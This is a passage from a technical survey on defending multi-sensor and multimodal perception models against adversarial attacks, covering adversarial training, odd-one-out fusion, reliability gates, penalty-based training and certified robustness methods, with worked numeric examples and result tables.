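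Fine-tuning on attacked examples can work very well against one particular attack. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that adversarial camouflage lowered the detection score of BEVFormer, a camera-only model, from 0.618 to 0.191. Fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged examples raised it back to 0.615. The score of a second camera model, CVT, fell from 0.609 to 0.307 under attack and rose to 0.567 after fine-tuning. The examples came from different camera positions than the test images, but they used the same kind of camouflage. New camouflage optimised against the fine-tuned models would be a harder test.

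Adversarial training against one attack may not protect against another attack on the same sensor. *SABER* (2025) replaced 10% of a camera detector's training data with PGD examples and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. An adversarial object inserted into the scene still lowered the detector's mAP and NDS substantially, even though the object was optimised on the original detector.

Fusion also makes adversarial training less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of their camera-LiDAR models on perturbations of the whole image, the whole LiDAR scan, or only the cars in either one. Training on one sensor often failed to protect against attacks on that same sensor. Full-image training made the early-fusion model less robust to camera attacks, except when the perturbations were so large that every model did very badly. It helped the middle-fusion model, but only against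 full-image attacks. LiDAR training helped against attacks on the whole scan, but when the attacker moved only the points on cars, the original model did better than every trained version. By contrast, image training made the camera-only detector more robust to full-image attacks of up to about 5 colour levels.

It also cost accuracy on clean data. On Waymo, full-image training cut the early-fusion model's mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. In one example from the middle-fusion model, the box around a car became far too large, which Wang and colleagues describe as overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker. Training on the whole LiDAR scan lowered early fusion's mAP to 0.301, and training only on the cars in the scan lowered it to 0.338. The costs on KITTI were:

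| Training | Early fusion | Middle fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Full image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Cars in image | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Full LiDAR scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Cars in LiDAR scan | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, full | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Full-image training reduces early fusion's mAP by 14% here, compared with 45% on Waymo, so the Waymo figure is a poor predictor of the loss on other data. In every comparison, training only on the cars reduces mAP less than training on the whole input.

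The training method may explain some of the disappointing results. To save time, Wang and colleagues trained with one FGSM step from a random starting point instead of PGD. Zhang and colleagues describe a known failure of such fast methods, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model becomes resistant to one-step attacks but not stronger ones. Repeating the experiment with PGD training would show how much of the problem is due to fusion.

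### Harm to the other sensor

Wang and colleagues then attacked the sensor they had left out of training. Full-image training made the models much worse under LiDAR attacks. LiDAR training usually made them worse under camera attacks, though by less. The exception was the middle-fusion model trained on the cars in the LiDAR scan, which resisted camera attacks as well as the original model did.

Kim and Ghosh's linear model suggests one way this could happen. In the earlier example, training against attacks on source 1 favours taking all the shared information from source 2. Compared with an even split, this reduces the damage of an attack on source 1 from 3 to 1 but increases that of an attack on source 2 from 5 to 7. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their networks shifted their reliance in this way.

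Lower accuracy on clean data is a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. A model with an mAP of 0.200 on clean data already scores 0.161 below the original, so it will probably score lower under a weak LiDAR attack even if the attack does no extra damage. Reporting each model's drop from its own clean score, as well as its score under attack, would separate a loss of accuracy from a new weakness. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a model, because the vehicle detects fewer objects in either case.

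### One unknown sensor

Yang and colleagues designed a defence for a model with at least three inputs, any one of which an attacker may corrupt. The defence looks for the input that is inconsistent with the others and relies on the rest. It adds two parts after the feature extractors, which stay unchanged.

The first is an odd-one-out network $o$, which compares the features $z_1, \dots, z_k$ from the $k$ sensors. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each sensor being the corrupted one and one for all of them being clean. The second is a set of $k+1$ small fusion networks, or paths. Path $e_i$ combines the features of every sensor except $i$, and the last path combines them all. The output weights each path by the matching probability:

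$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z).$$

In the earlier example, the camera, LiDAR and radar had margins of +2, +3 and +1 for "car", and an attacker forced the camera's margin to −10. Suppose each path simply averages the margins it receives, and the odd-one-out network is 90% sure that the camera is corrupted:

| Path | Weight | Margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without camera | 0.90 | +2.0 | +1.80 |
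| Without LiDAR | 0.03 | −4.5 | −0.14 |
| Without radar | 0.02 | −3.5 | −0.07 |
| All three sensors | 0.05 | −2.0 | −0.10 |

The total is about +1.5, so the model still detects the car. If the attacker also fooled the odd-one-out network into giving 0.4 to the first path and 0.6 to the last, the total would be −0.4 and the model would miss the car.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model processes a clean input. The loss rewards a correct prediction and a high probability for "all clean".
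2. For each sensor in turn, an attack perturbs that sensor's input, using the gradient of the whole model, including the new parts.
3. The loss rewards a correct prediction on each attacked input and a high probability for the sensor under attack.
4. Training updates the odd-one-out network and the fusion paths but leaves the feature extractors unchanged.

On KITTI, this meant training 6.8 million parameters and leaving 201 million unchanged. The saving was smaller for the kitchen video model, where the trained part had 57.9 million parameters and the extractors had 30.8 million.

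The next table gives average precision for cars on KITTI. The attacks are those that nearly disabled the undefended model, recomputed for each defended model by an attacker with full knowledge of its defence.

| Fusion | Clean | Camera attacked | LiDAR depth map attacked | Stereo depth map attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
| Ordinary fusion layer, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
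| Learned gate, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Same, with a random odd-one-out network | 90.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Model without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Odd-one-out fusion comes within 3.0 to 5.4 points of a model that never had the attacked input, but loses 2.9 points on clean data. The random version shows that the extra paths alone don't protect the model. The model must also identify which sensor to exclude. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network identified the corrupted sensor 93.5% to 98.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

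The defence does less well when the inputs have less in common. On the kitchen videos, it identified the corrupted input 73% to 89% of the time but recognised clean inputs only 67% of the time. It raised accuracy on actions under attack from zero to between 16.8% and 22.1%. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy under an audio attack from 56.9% to 73.2%, but a version with a random odd-one-out network reached 74.5%, so the protection against audio attacks seems to come from the training or the extra paths rather than from finding the corrupted input. The trained network did help against attacks on video and text.

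Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works matters a great deal, because a weaker attack can miss its flaws. Yang and colleagues also tried a weaker attack on the picture, using perturbations computed on a separate single-input classifier. Under this attack, the learned gate scored 22.7% on the kitchen videos, slightly more than the 21.9% of a model that did not use the picture. When the attack used the gate's own gradient, the gate scored 6.2%.

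Odd-one-out fusion needs at least three inputs, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong. With three inputs, if an attacker corrupts two so that they agree, the clean one looks like the odd one out. In the example, if the camera and LiDAR both had margins of −10, the model might exclude the radar, and the path that fuses the other two would give −10. No path excludes two sensors, so even a perfect odd-one-out network couldn't remove both corrupted inputs. Yang and colleagues leave physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

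The second limit may already matter on KITTI, because changing what the cameras record would probably disturb the stereo depth map as well.

### Gates that weight sensors by reliability

A gate is a simpler way to handle one unreliable sensor. It estimates how reliable each sensor currently is and weights that sensor's features accordingly. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), for example, computes a confidence score for each of the two sensors and uses the scores to balance them. This method is designed for sensor malfunctions, whereas an attacker may try to make the compromised sensor look reliable.

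An attacker can. *Beyond Simple Fusion* (2025), which judges sentiment from text, sound and video, includes a gate that computes

$$h = \sum_m \mathrm{Softmax}_m\!\big(z_m\, e^{-H(h_m)/\tau}\big)\, h_m ,$$

where $h_m$ are the features of input $m$, $z_m$ is a learned score and $H$ is the entropy of the features, which is low when they look certain. Suppose two inputs both have a score of 2, $\tau$ is 1, and the entropies are 0.2 and 1.0. The second input then gets 29% of the weight. If an attacker makes its features look more certain, so that their entropy falls to 0.1, its weight rises to 54%. The attack gains influence as well as changing the features. The model's training does include adversarial perturbations, but of the features after fusion, so it doesn't cover an attack that targets the gate through one input.

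Confidence can be unreliable even without an attacker. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested gates on a late-fusion model of Reddit data by making either its text or its tabular input fail. The table shows the error rates.

| Condition | No gate | Confidence gate | Competence gate | Best single input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs working | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.234 |
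| Text fails | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Tabular data fail | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.234 |

The confidence gate made no difference because predictions from the failed input still had high confidence. A gate based on estimated competence removed most of the extra error caused by the failure but did slightly worse when both inputs worked. These results are for outages, not attacks, so the competence gate could do much worse under attack.

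How well a gate protects a model also depends on its training data. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) combined camera images with sonar. A gate trained on clean data gave inconsistent protection as the images got worse, while one trained on degraded images stayed considerably more accurate under severe degradation. In the KITTI table above, a gate trained on adversarial perturbations did far better than the undefended model but still lost 32 to 48 points.

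A gate can even do harm. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studied a gate that accepts or rejects a model's answers, with its threshold set on clean data. Under attack, the gate accepted most of the wrong answers it would otherwise have rejected, and the system did worse than with no gate. This gate filters answers rather than sensors, but like a sensor gate, it works only if an attack leaves the reliability signal intact.

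Zhou and colleagues propose a more cautious design for cameras and radar. Their gate would weight the sensors based on each one's uncertainty, the agreement between them, and optionally how well each fits a prediction from earlier scenes. It could set the weights separately for each region, so that a distortion in one corner of the image doesn't reduce the weight given to the rest. If one sensor were severely attacked, the system would switch to a pathway that relies mainly on the other.

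To train the gate, they suggest running a camera-only, a radar-dominant and a fused pathway on each example and giving more weight to those with lower loss:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j/\tau}} .$$

If a blurred image leads to losses of 2.0 for the camera, 0.5 for radar and 1.0 for fusion, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the target weights are 4%, 71% and 26% respectively. The gate learns to predict these weights from signals available on the road, where the losses are unknown. Zhou and colleagues say they did not evaluate this design as a defence. They recommend testing any such gate against moderate as well as strong perturbations, and against kinds absent from training, and checking whether it reduces the weight of the corrupted sensor.

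### Checks that sensors agree

Attackers who know how measurements relate to each other can often get past the consistency checks described earlier, as *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulated a coordinated attack in which a false object appears in the camera image and a matching cluster of points appears in the LiDAR data. It deceived a perception model in 85.5% of attacks on 400 KITTI scenes. The attack edited recorded data to imitate the outcome of two synchronised physical attacks, so the figure does not account for the difficulty of carrying them out together. The result shows that fusion can accept a false object when the camera and LiDAR data agree, but it does not measure how often a dedicated consistency check would have caught the attack.

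The better published checks include a test against an attacker who tries to stay consistent. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) did this for a detector of attacks on models that read images and text. The same idea, written for sensors, is to maximise

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda\, C(x+\delta),$$

where $C$ is the check's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. At a low $\lambda$ the attack does damage but is easy to detect, and at a high $\lambda$ it is hard to detect but may do little damage. The defence fails if some value in between achieves both.

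In that study, the check did no better than chance at separating attacked from clean inputs only at the highest $\lambda$, where the attack succeeded 6.8% of the time. This is encouraging, but the attacker minimised a stand-in for the alarm score rather than the score itself, so a more direct attack could do better. The result also depends on the attacker's goal conflicting with staying consistent, and the two need not conflict when an attacker hides a car from every sensor.

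### Several sensors

To defend against attacks on either sensor or both, a model can be trained on perturbations of both. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this worked better than training on perturbations of one sensor, but the gains were modest. Early-fusion models became somewhat more robust than the original model to attacks on the whole image or the whole LiDAR scan. Middle-fusion models remained less robust than the original to camera attacks, and every jointly trained model was less robust when the attacker moved only the LiDAR points on cars. Perturbing only the cars during joint training nearly always gave the best result, even against attacks on the whole input.

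These tests attacked one sensor at a time, so they don't show how the jointly trained models handle the joint attacks they trained on. The modest gains may be partly because training against joint attacks doesn't favour a balanced use of the two sensors, as in the linear model.

Joint training worked better against one physical attack, the adversarial object on a vehicle's roof. Tu and colleagues trained their camera-LiDAR detector against this object. Optimising a new object at every step would have been too slow, so they kept updating the same one, five times for each update of the detector. They also added feature denoising, which adds layers to the image network that average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image. The table shows the results on XENITH.

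| Defence | Vehicle hidden | False object created | Either | AP on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% | 84.64% |
| JPEG compression of the image | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% | 84.52% |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% | 83.97% |

Adversarial training without denoising reduced the overall success rate to 14.97%. The full defence removed 92% of the missed vehicles but only 36% of the false objects. Tu and colleagues attribute many of these false objects to the projection errors described earlier, which adversarial training doesn't correct. They also warn that the defence is specific to this kind of attack. Since denoising strengthens only the image branch, a good re-test would optimise a new object mainly through the LiDAR branch.

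### Penalising sensitivity to every input

VARMAT, the defence that Zhang and colleagues developed alongside their vulnerability-aware attack, tries to reduce the model's sensitivity itself. It adds a penalty to the loss during adversarial training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L(f(x),y)\| .$$

Each term in the sum is the size of the gradient for one input, so the model can lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to any input. During training, every input gets the same share of the perturbation budget, and a single gradient step produces the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues report that the penalty adds very little training time.

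They combined VARMAT with four fast kinds of adversarial training. The next table shows robust accuracy at attack strength 0.5 for the largest gain on each of three datasets, plus one weak case. AVMNIST pairs handwritten digits with sound.

| Dataset and training method | Uniform PGD, without → with VARMAT | Weighted PGD, without → with VARMAT | Clean accuracy, without → with VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
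| CMU-MOSEI, FGSM-RS | 55.76% → 68.49% | 55.12% → 64.91% | 78.83% → 79.15% |
| UR-FUNNY, FGSM-PCO | 41.21% → 59.55% | 35.82% → 58.03% | 62.48% → 63.89% |
| AVMNIST, FGSM-EP | 0.35% → 11.08% | 0.06% → 8.53% | 67.72% → 62.16% |
| AVMNIST, FGSM-PCO | 1.17% → 5.70% | 0.37% → 0.84% | 68.10% → 66.76% |

The largest gain is 22.21 points, against the weighted attack on UR-FUNNY. On AVMNIST, the gain reaches 11.19 points under a one-step weighted attack, but the model is still right only 12.74% of the time.

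VARMAT is unusual in having been tested against an attacker who shifts the attack budget towards the most vulnerable input. If VARMAT evens out the inputs' vulnerabilities, this shift should add less damage than it does without VARMAT. The added damage shrank for three of the four training methods on CMU-MOSEI but for only two of the four on UR-FUNNY. VARMAT makes these models more robust overall, but the evidence that it evens out the vulnerabilities is mixed.

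Concentrating the defence on the weakest input did worse. The table shows accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under uniform PGD at strength 0.5.

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 55.76% | 63.77% | 63.79% | 61.73% |
| VARMAT, penalty on all inputs | 68.49% | 68.58% | 67.46% | 65.58% |
| Penalty on the most vulnerable input only | 62.63% | 66.79% | 65.15% | 63.45% |
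| Attacks on video only | 51.88% | 59.96% | 62.76% | 64.98% |
| Attacks with the weighted budget | 35.54% | 17.51% | 52.14% | 26.60% |

Training only against attacks on video, the most vulnerable input of the undefended model, did worse than ordinary adversarial training in three of four cases. Training on the weighted attack did much worse in all four. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the budgets interferes with methods that reuse perturbations from earlier rounds of training. But accuracy also fell by 20 points with FGSM-RS, which doesn't reuse them, so something else must contribute.

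The comparison between the two penalties somewhat favours VARMAT because it uses uniform attacks. To first order, the gain from a uniform attack is proportional to the sum of the sensitivities, which is close to what VARMAT penalises. If an attacker puts the whole budget on one input, the gain is proportional to the largest sensitivity, so a penalty on the most vulnerable input might do better. Repeating the ablation with single-input attacks would show whether it does.

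### The overfitting trap

Zhang and colleagues tried penalising the vulnerability score used in the attack, which is the gradient multiplied by the size of the features. They found this defence flawed because a network can lower the score by shrinking its features towards zero. This also reduces how much the attacker can change the features, because the attack's limit is a fraction of their size.

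| Test | Penalty | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on features | Gradient × feature size | 75.83% | 74.52% | 74.31% | 72.80% |
| Attack on features | Gradient only (VARMAT) | 68.49% | 68.58% | 67.46% | 65.58% |
| Attack on raw inputs | Gradient × feature size | 7.15% | 29.51% | 13.74% | 2.76% |
| Attack on raw inputs | Gradient only (VARMAT) | 9.58% | 50.03% | 39.33% | 53.67% |

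The trapped models appear the most robust under attacks on features, where they score close to their clean accuracy, but attacks on the raw inputs show that most of this robustness isn't real. VARMAT also does poorly against attacks on the raw inputs, scoring only 9.58% when combined with FGSM-RS, the method that gave its largest gain on this dataset. The raw-input test doesn't include ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether VARMAT helps against these attacks.

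Anyone adapting VARMAT to a vehicle should therefore attack the images and point clouds themselves. The penalty would also need the reference amounts described earlier to put the sensors' gradients on one scale. Many LiDAR pipelines have zero gradients almost everywhere, so the penalty would appear to be satisfied but have no effect.

### Re-testing when the attacker can move the budget

Testing a defended model only with the old attack can make the defence look far better than it is. Suppose a model has sensitivities of 6 for the camera, 3 for LiDAR and 2 for radar, a margin of 4.5, and a shared attack budget of 1. The best attack puts the whole budget on the camera and gains 6, which exceeds the margin, so it succeeds. After adversarial training on the camera, the sensitivities are 2, 5 and 2. The same camera attack now gains only 2, which suggests that the attacker needs three times as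 large a budget as before. But moving the original budget to LiDAR gains 5, so the model still fails.

The tester therefore has to measure the sensitivities again after every change to the model. Results from a similar detector can't replace this measurement, since *AdvMTO* found that the more damaging sensor to attack differed between two camera-LiDAR detectors. To re-test, the tester can run the short search described earlier over single-sensor, uniform and proportional splits. If the defence includes a gate or an alarm, the tester has to include it in the attack's gradient and try several values of $\lambda$.

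| Defence | Did the published test move the attack? | Re-test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one sensor (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, to the other sensor | Both sensors under a shared budget |
| Joint training (Wang and colleagues) | Each sensor alone | Both sensors together, with PGD |
| Training on a roof object (Tu and colleagues) | No | A new object, optimised through each branch and through both |
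| Odd-one-out fusion (Yang and colleagues) | Each input alone | Two inputs at once, made to agree, with a term that misleads the odd-one-out network |
| VARMAT (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, by weights and to single inputs | Raw inputs, with several splits |
| Camera-radar gate (Zhou and colleagues) | Not yet tested | Perturbations that raise the corrupted sensor's weight and change its features |

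The tester should also take the attacks computed on the undefended model and replay them on the defended one. Gates and odd-one-out networks often produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where gradients nearly vanish, so a new attack may fail only because its search got stuck. If the old perturbations do more damage than the new ones under the same limits, the new search has failed, and its result is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

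## Certified guarantees for limits on each sensor

Researchers tested the defences in the previous section only by attacking them, so a stronger attack could still break them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within stated limits changes the model's output on a given input. Suppose PGD changes the output at 3 colour levels and a certificate covers 1 level. The smallest perturbation that changes the output is then between 1 and 3 levels, whereas without the certificate it could be arbitrarily small.

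### Why the limits form a region

With several sensors, a certificate covers a set of budget combinations. *SAGG* gives formulas for two cases, based on the Lipschitz constants $L_i$ described earlier. If an attacker perturbs only sensor $v$, the output is safe up to $\text{margin}/(2L_v)$. If the attacker perturbs all $M$ sensors by the same amount, it is safe up to

$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{2\sqrt{M\sum_i L_i^2}} .$$

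If a model has a margin of 6 and constants of 3 for the camera and 1 for the LiDAR, in a common unit, the guarantee covers a perturbation of 1 on the camera alone, 3 on the LiDAR alone, or 0.67 on both. Reporting only 0.67 would hide how much perturbation the model can tolerate on the LiDAR alone, while reporting only 1 and 3 could lead readers to think the model withstands both at once, when together they could cut the margin by up to 12. For three sensors, the region consists of triples with one budget per sensor.

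The methods below don't need Lipschitz constants. They use only the model's outputs on many randomly altered copies of the input.

### How MMCert works

The limits in *MMCert*, as mentioned earlier, count changed elements. An element can be a pixel, a LiDAR point or a video frame, and the attacker may give it any value. The method has four steps:

1. Keep $k_i$ randomly chosen elements out of the $n_i$ in each modality and discard the rest.
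2. Run the model on what remains, and repeat with new random choices.
3. Output the most frequent answer.
4. From the vote counts, compute a lower limit $p_A$ on the winner's true vote share and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's.

Suppose the attacker changes $r_i$ elements in modality $i$. A random sample that contains none of them is the same as before the attack. The probability of drawing such a sample is

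$$Q = \prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i} .$$

In the worst case, every other sample switches from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then loses at most $1-Q$ of the votes and the runner-up gains at most $1-Q$. Apart from small rounding terms, the output is safe if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-Q).$$

For example, one could divide a camera image into 10 patches and a LiDAR scan into 10 clusters, and keep two patches and one cluster each time. If $p_A$ is 82% and $p_B$ is 18%, the lead is 64 percentage points.

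| Camera changes | LiDAR changes | $Q$ | Lead needed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.62 | 76 points | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 56 points | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 40 points | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 60 points | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 72 points | No |

The first three rows all have two changes in total. The case with both changes in the camera image is the hardest to certify, because the method keeps more of the camera's elements and so is more likely to include a changed one. If it kept one element from each sensor, certification would need a lead of 40 points for two changes in the same sensor and 38 for changes split between sensors, so splitting them would make little difference. The votes don't prove that an attack on two camera patches would fail, though it still might.

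The same votes support three different claims:

| Type of claim | Largest limits in the example |
|---|---|
| Attacks on one sensor | 1 camera change, or 3 LiDAR changes |
| Any split of a total | 1 change in total |
| Separate caps, both used at once | 1 camera change and 1 LiDAR change |

Combining the two single-sensor limits would be a mistake. One camera change and three LiDAR changes together need a lead of 88 points.

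For large inputs, each changed element counts against the guarantee with a weight roughly equal to the fraction of that sensor's elements the method keeps, and these weights add up across sensors. The certified region is therefore close to the shared-sum budget described earlier. A defender can withstand more changes to an exposed sensor by keeping fewer of its elements, as long as the model still works. In *MMCert*'s road experiments, this gave better guarantees when the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels.

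### What MMCert certified

One experiment used RAVDESS, a set of videos of people speaking with different emotions. Each clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 sound values, and the method kept 5 frames and 1,000 sound values per sample. With up to 8 changes in each modality, it guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips. An older method that pools all the elements before sampling guaranteed none.

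With up to 10 changes in each modality, the guaranteed share fell to zero. It stayed above 40% if the attacker could only add elements and above 60% if they could only delete them.

The zero comes from using only 100 samples per clip. Even if all 100 agree, they prove a vote share of only about 91.5% at the chosen confidence level. Certifying 10 changes in each modality requires a lead of 92.7 points, so no clip could pass, however robust the model. The older method needs a lead of about 92 points for 8 changes in each modality, so its zero may have much the same cause. More samples would raise the vote share that can be proved, but computing time would grow in proportion.

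The same number of changes also disturbs the picture and the sound to very different degrees here. Eight image frames last about 0.27 seconds, while eight sound values last about 0.36 milliseconds, so the guarantee covers a substantial interruption of the picture but only a brief click in the sound.

In the other experiment, a model marked the drivable road in 58 KITTI scenes from a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The scores were pixel accuracy, F-score (a combination of precision and recall) and overlap with the true road area, and only pixels with a guaranteed label could count as correct. *MMCert* did better than the older method at every combination of limits tested.

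The guarantee covers only a small number of changed pixels. No vote can have a lead above 100 percentage points, so $Q$ must be at least 0.5. Because the method kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, this allows at most 35 changed colour pixels or about 320 changed depth pixels, even with unlimited samples and perfect agreement. By comparison, a car that measures 100 by 60 pixels covers 6,000 pixels. Ordinary PGD changes nearly every pixel slightly, so the guarantee does not cover it.

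### Certifying a car that turns or moves

Noise is an alternative to discarding elements. For a single input, randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies and takes a vote. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the usual guarantee as an ℓ2 radius of

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With vote shares of 84% and 16%, the radius is about $\sigma$.

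*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to camera-LiDAR detectors. Its attacker rotates the car ahead or changes its distance. Either change alters too many pixels and points for an ordinary certified radius to cover, but it can be described by a single number, the angle or the distance. That number determines the changes to both the image and the point cloud, so the attacker has no budget to divide between sensors.

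The method splits the range of angles into small intervals and tests one angle in each. At each tested angle, it adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ to the image and $\sigma_p$ to the LiDAR points, runs the detector 1,000 times, and uses the median output. Let $a_x$ be the largest ℓ2 change to the image between a tested angle and any nearby untested one, divided by $\sigma_x$, and let $a_p$ be the same ratio for the LiDAR points and $\sigma_p$. The median at the untested angle can then be no lower than the percentile

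$$\underline{q} = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_p^2}\right)$$

at the tested angle. If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and $\underline{q}$ is 16%. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies at every tested angle give a confidence of 0.8 or more, the median confidence is at least 0.8 across the whole range. In practice the method needs a slightly larger share to allow for sampling error.

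The expression under the root is a sum of squares shared across the sensors, with the change to each sensor's data measured relative to the noise added to that sensor. Adding more noise to one sensor allows larger changes to its data, provided the detector can still work with the noisier data.

Huang and colleagues certify a box's position by bounding each of the seven numbers that describe the box, then calculating the smallest overlap with the true box that is possible within those bounds.

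The tests covered two fusion detectors and two single-sensor detectors on 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement. Without an attack, all four detected the car and located it accurately in every scene. The table shows the share of scenes with a guarantee over the widest ranges tested. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "accurate" means an overlap above 50%.

| Detector | Detected, turned up to 30° | Accurate, turned up to 30° | Detected, 10–15 m away | Accurate, 10–15 m away |
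|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (fusion) | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv (fusion) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the version published at the AAAI conference, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) report that certified results for fusion models are up to 48.39 points higher than for single-sensor models, which matches the last column for CLOCs. Under rotation, however, the camera-only detector had guaranteed detection in more scenes than the fusion model CLOCs did.

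The confidence threshold matters too. At 0.5 instead of 0.8, the LiDAR detector's guaranteed detection rate under rotation rises from zero to 62.9%.

A low certified score doesn't prove that a detector is fragile. When Huang and colleagues searched for the worst rotation angle up to 30°, the smoothed CLOCs still placed the car accurately in 98.4% of scenes, but they could guarantee this in only 53.2%. The gap was even wider for FocalsConv with the car 10 to 12 m away, where it detected the car in 96.8% of scenes in the search but the guarantee covered only 4.8%. For detection under rotation, the guarantees were much closer to the search results.

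The proof also assumes that, within a small enough interval, the two end points produce the largest difference between images or point clouds. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on simulated images but did not prove it.

### A joint certificate for text and images

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on the number of changed elements with an ℓ2 limit. The model is a safety filter that reads an image and a text. The attacker may append up to $d$ tokens (word pieces) to the text and change the image by up to $\epsilon$ in ℓ2 norm.

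They prove that separate certificates for text and image cannot simply be combined, for much the same reason as in the *MMCert* example. Their method instead calculates the worst case when both the text and the image are changed. They tested it on memes whose picture and text are harmful only when combined.

| Certificate | Average image radius | Average number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
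| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The radius of 3.76 in the last row applies when the attacker adds one token, but the average radius was 3.21 at the largest certified number of tokens.

These guarantees rely on an unusually sensitive filter, which labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies trigger an alarm. An attacker has to suppress nearly every alarm to get past the filter, but the filter may also flag many harmless inputs.

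Delattre and colleagues also tried *MMCert*'s kind of sampling on 100 of these memes. It certified none of them, even when it kept half of the text and image, because samples often lost the combination that made the meme harmful. The comparison seems uneven, however, because the average share of unsafe votes at that setting was 12%, far above the 0.0046% that their own method requires. Still, the result suggests that discarding elements suits tasks in which many elements carry the same evidence.

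They name multi-sensor fusion as a possible use but did not test it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes end-to-end certification of multimodal fusion as still challenging. No published certificate appears to give a camera, a LiDAR and a radar separate budgets in an object detector.

### Accuracy, computing time and attacks outside the limits

A certificate applies to the smoothed model, which can perform worse than the original. With the car turned by up to 20°, the ordinary CLOCs detected it in every scene, even at the worst angle found, while the smoothed version detected it in only 50%. At up to 30°, the ordinary version detected it in 3.2% of scenes and the smoothed version in 50%. In the safety filter, smoothing only the appended text, along with moderate image noise, left accuracy at 94.0%, but smoothing the whole text cut it to 33.8%.

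Computing the certificates also takes far too long for a moving vehicle. *COMMIT* needs 600,000 detector runs to certify one scene over the full range of angles, although these can be done before deployment. The joint text-image certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

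The same ℓ2 radius allows a smaller uniform shift in colour values when the image is larger. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows every value in the 64-by-87-pixel images used for *COMMIT* to shift by about 2 levels out of 255. In a full nuScenes image, the same radius allows a shift of only 0.12 levels.

Most of the physical attacks described earlier fall outside these limits. A printed patch changes thousands of pixels, and an object on a roof changes both the image and the LiDAR points in ways that no rotation or shift can reproduce. A delay replaces an entire reading. Li and colleagues also list jamming among sensor attacks, and a jammed sensor may produce no usable data.

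The frustum attack on LiDAR comes closest to fitting within the certified limits, because it often needed fewer than 20 added points. If a model kept 1% of a 70,000-point scan in each sample, *MMCert*'s formula would cover 20 added points with a lead of only 22 percentage points in the vote. But a car 80 m away returns at most 100 LiDAR points, so a sample would contain at most one of them on average. The camera would then have to provide nearly all the evidence that the car is there.
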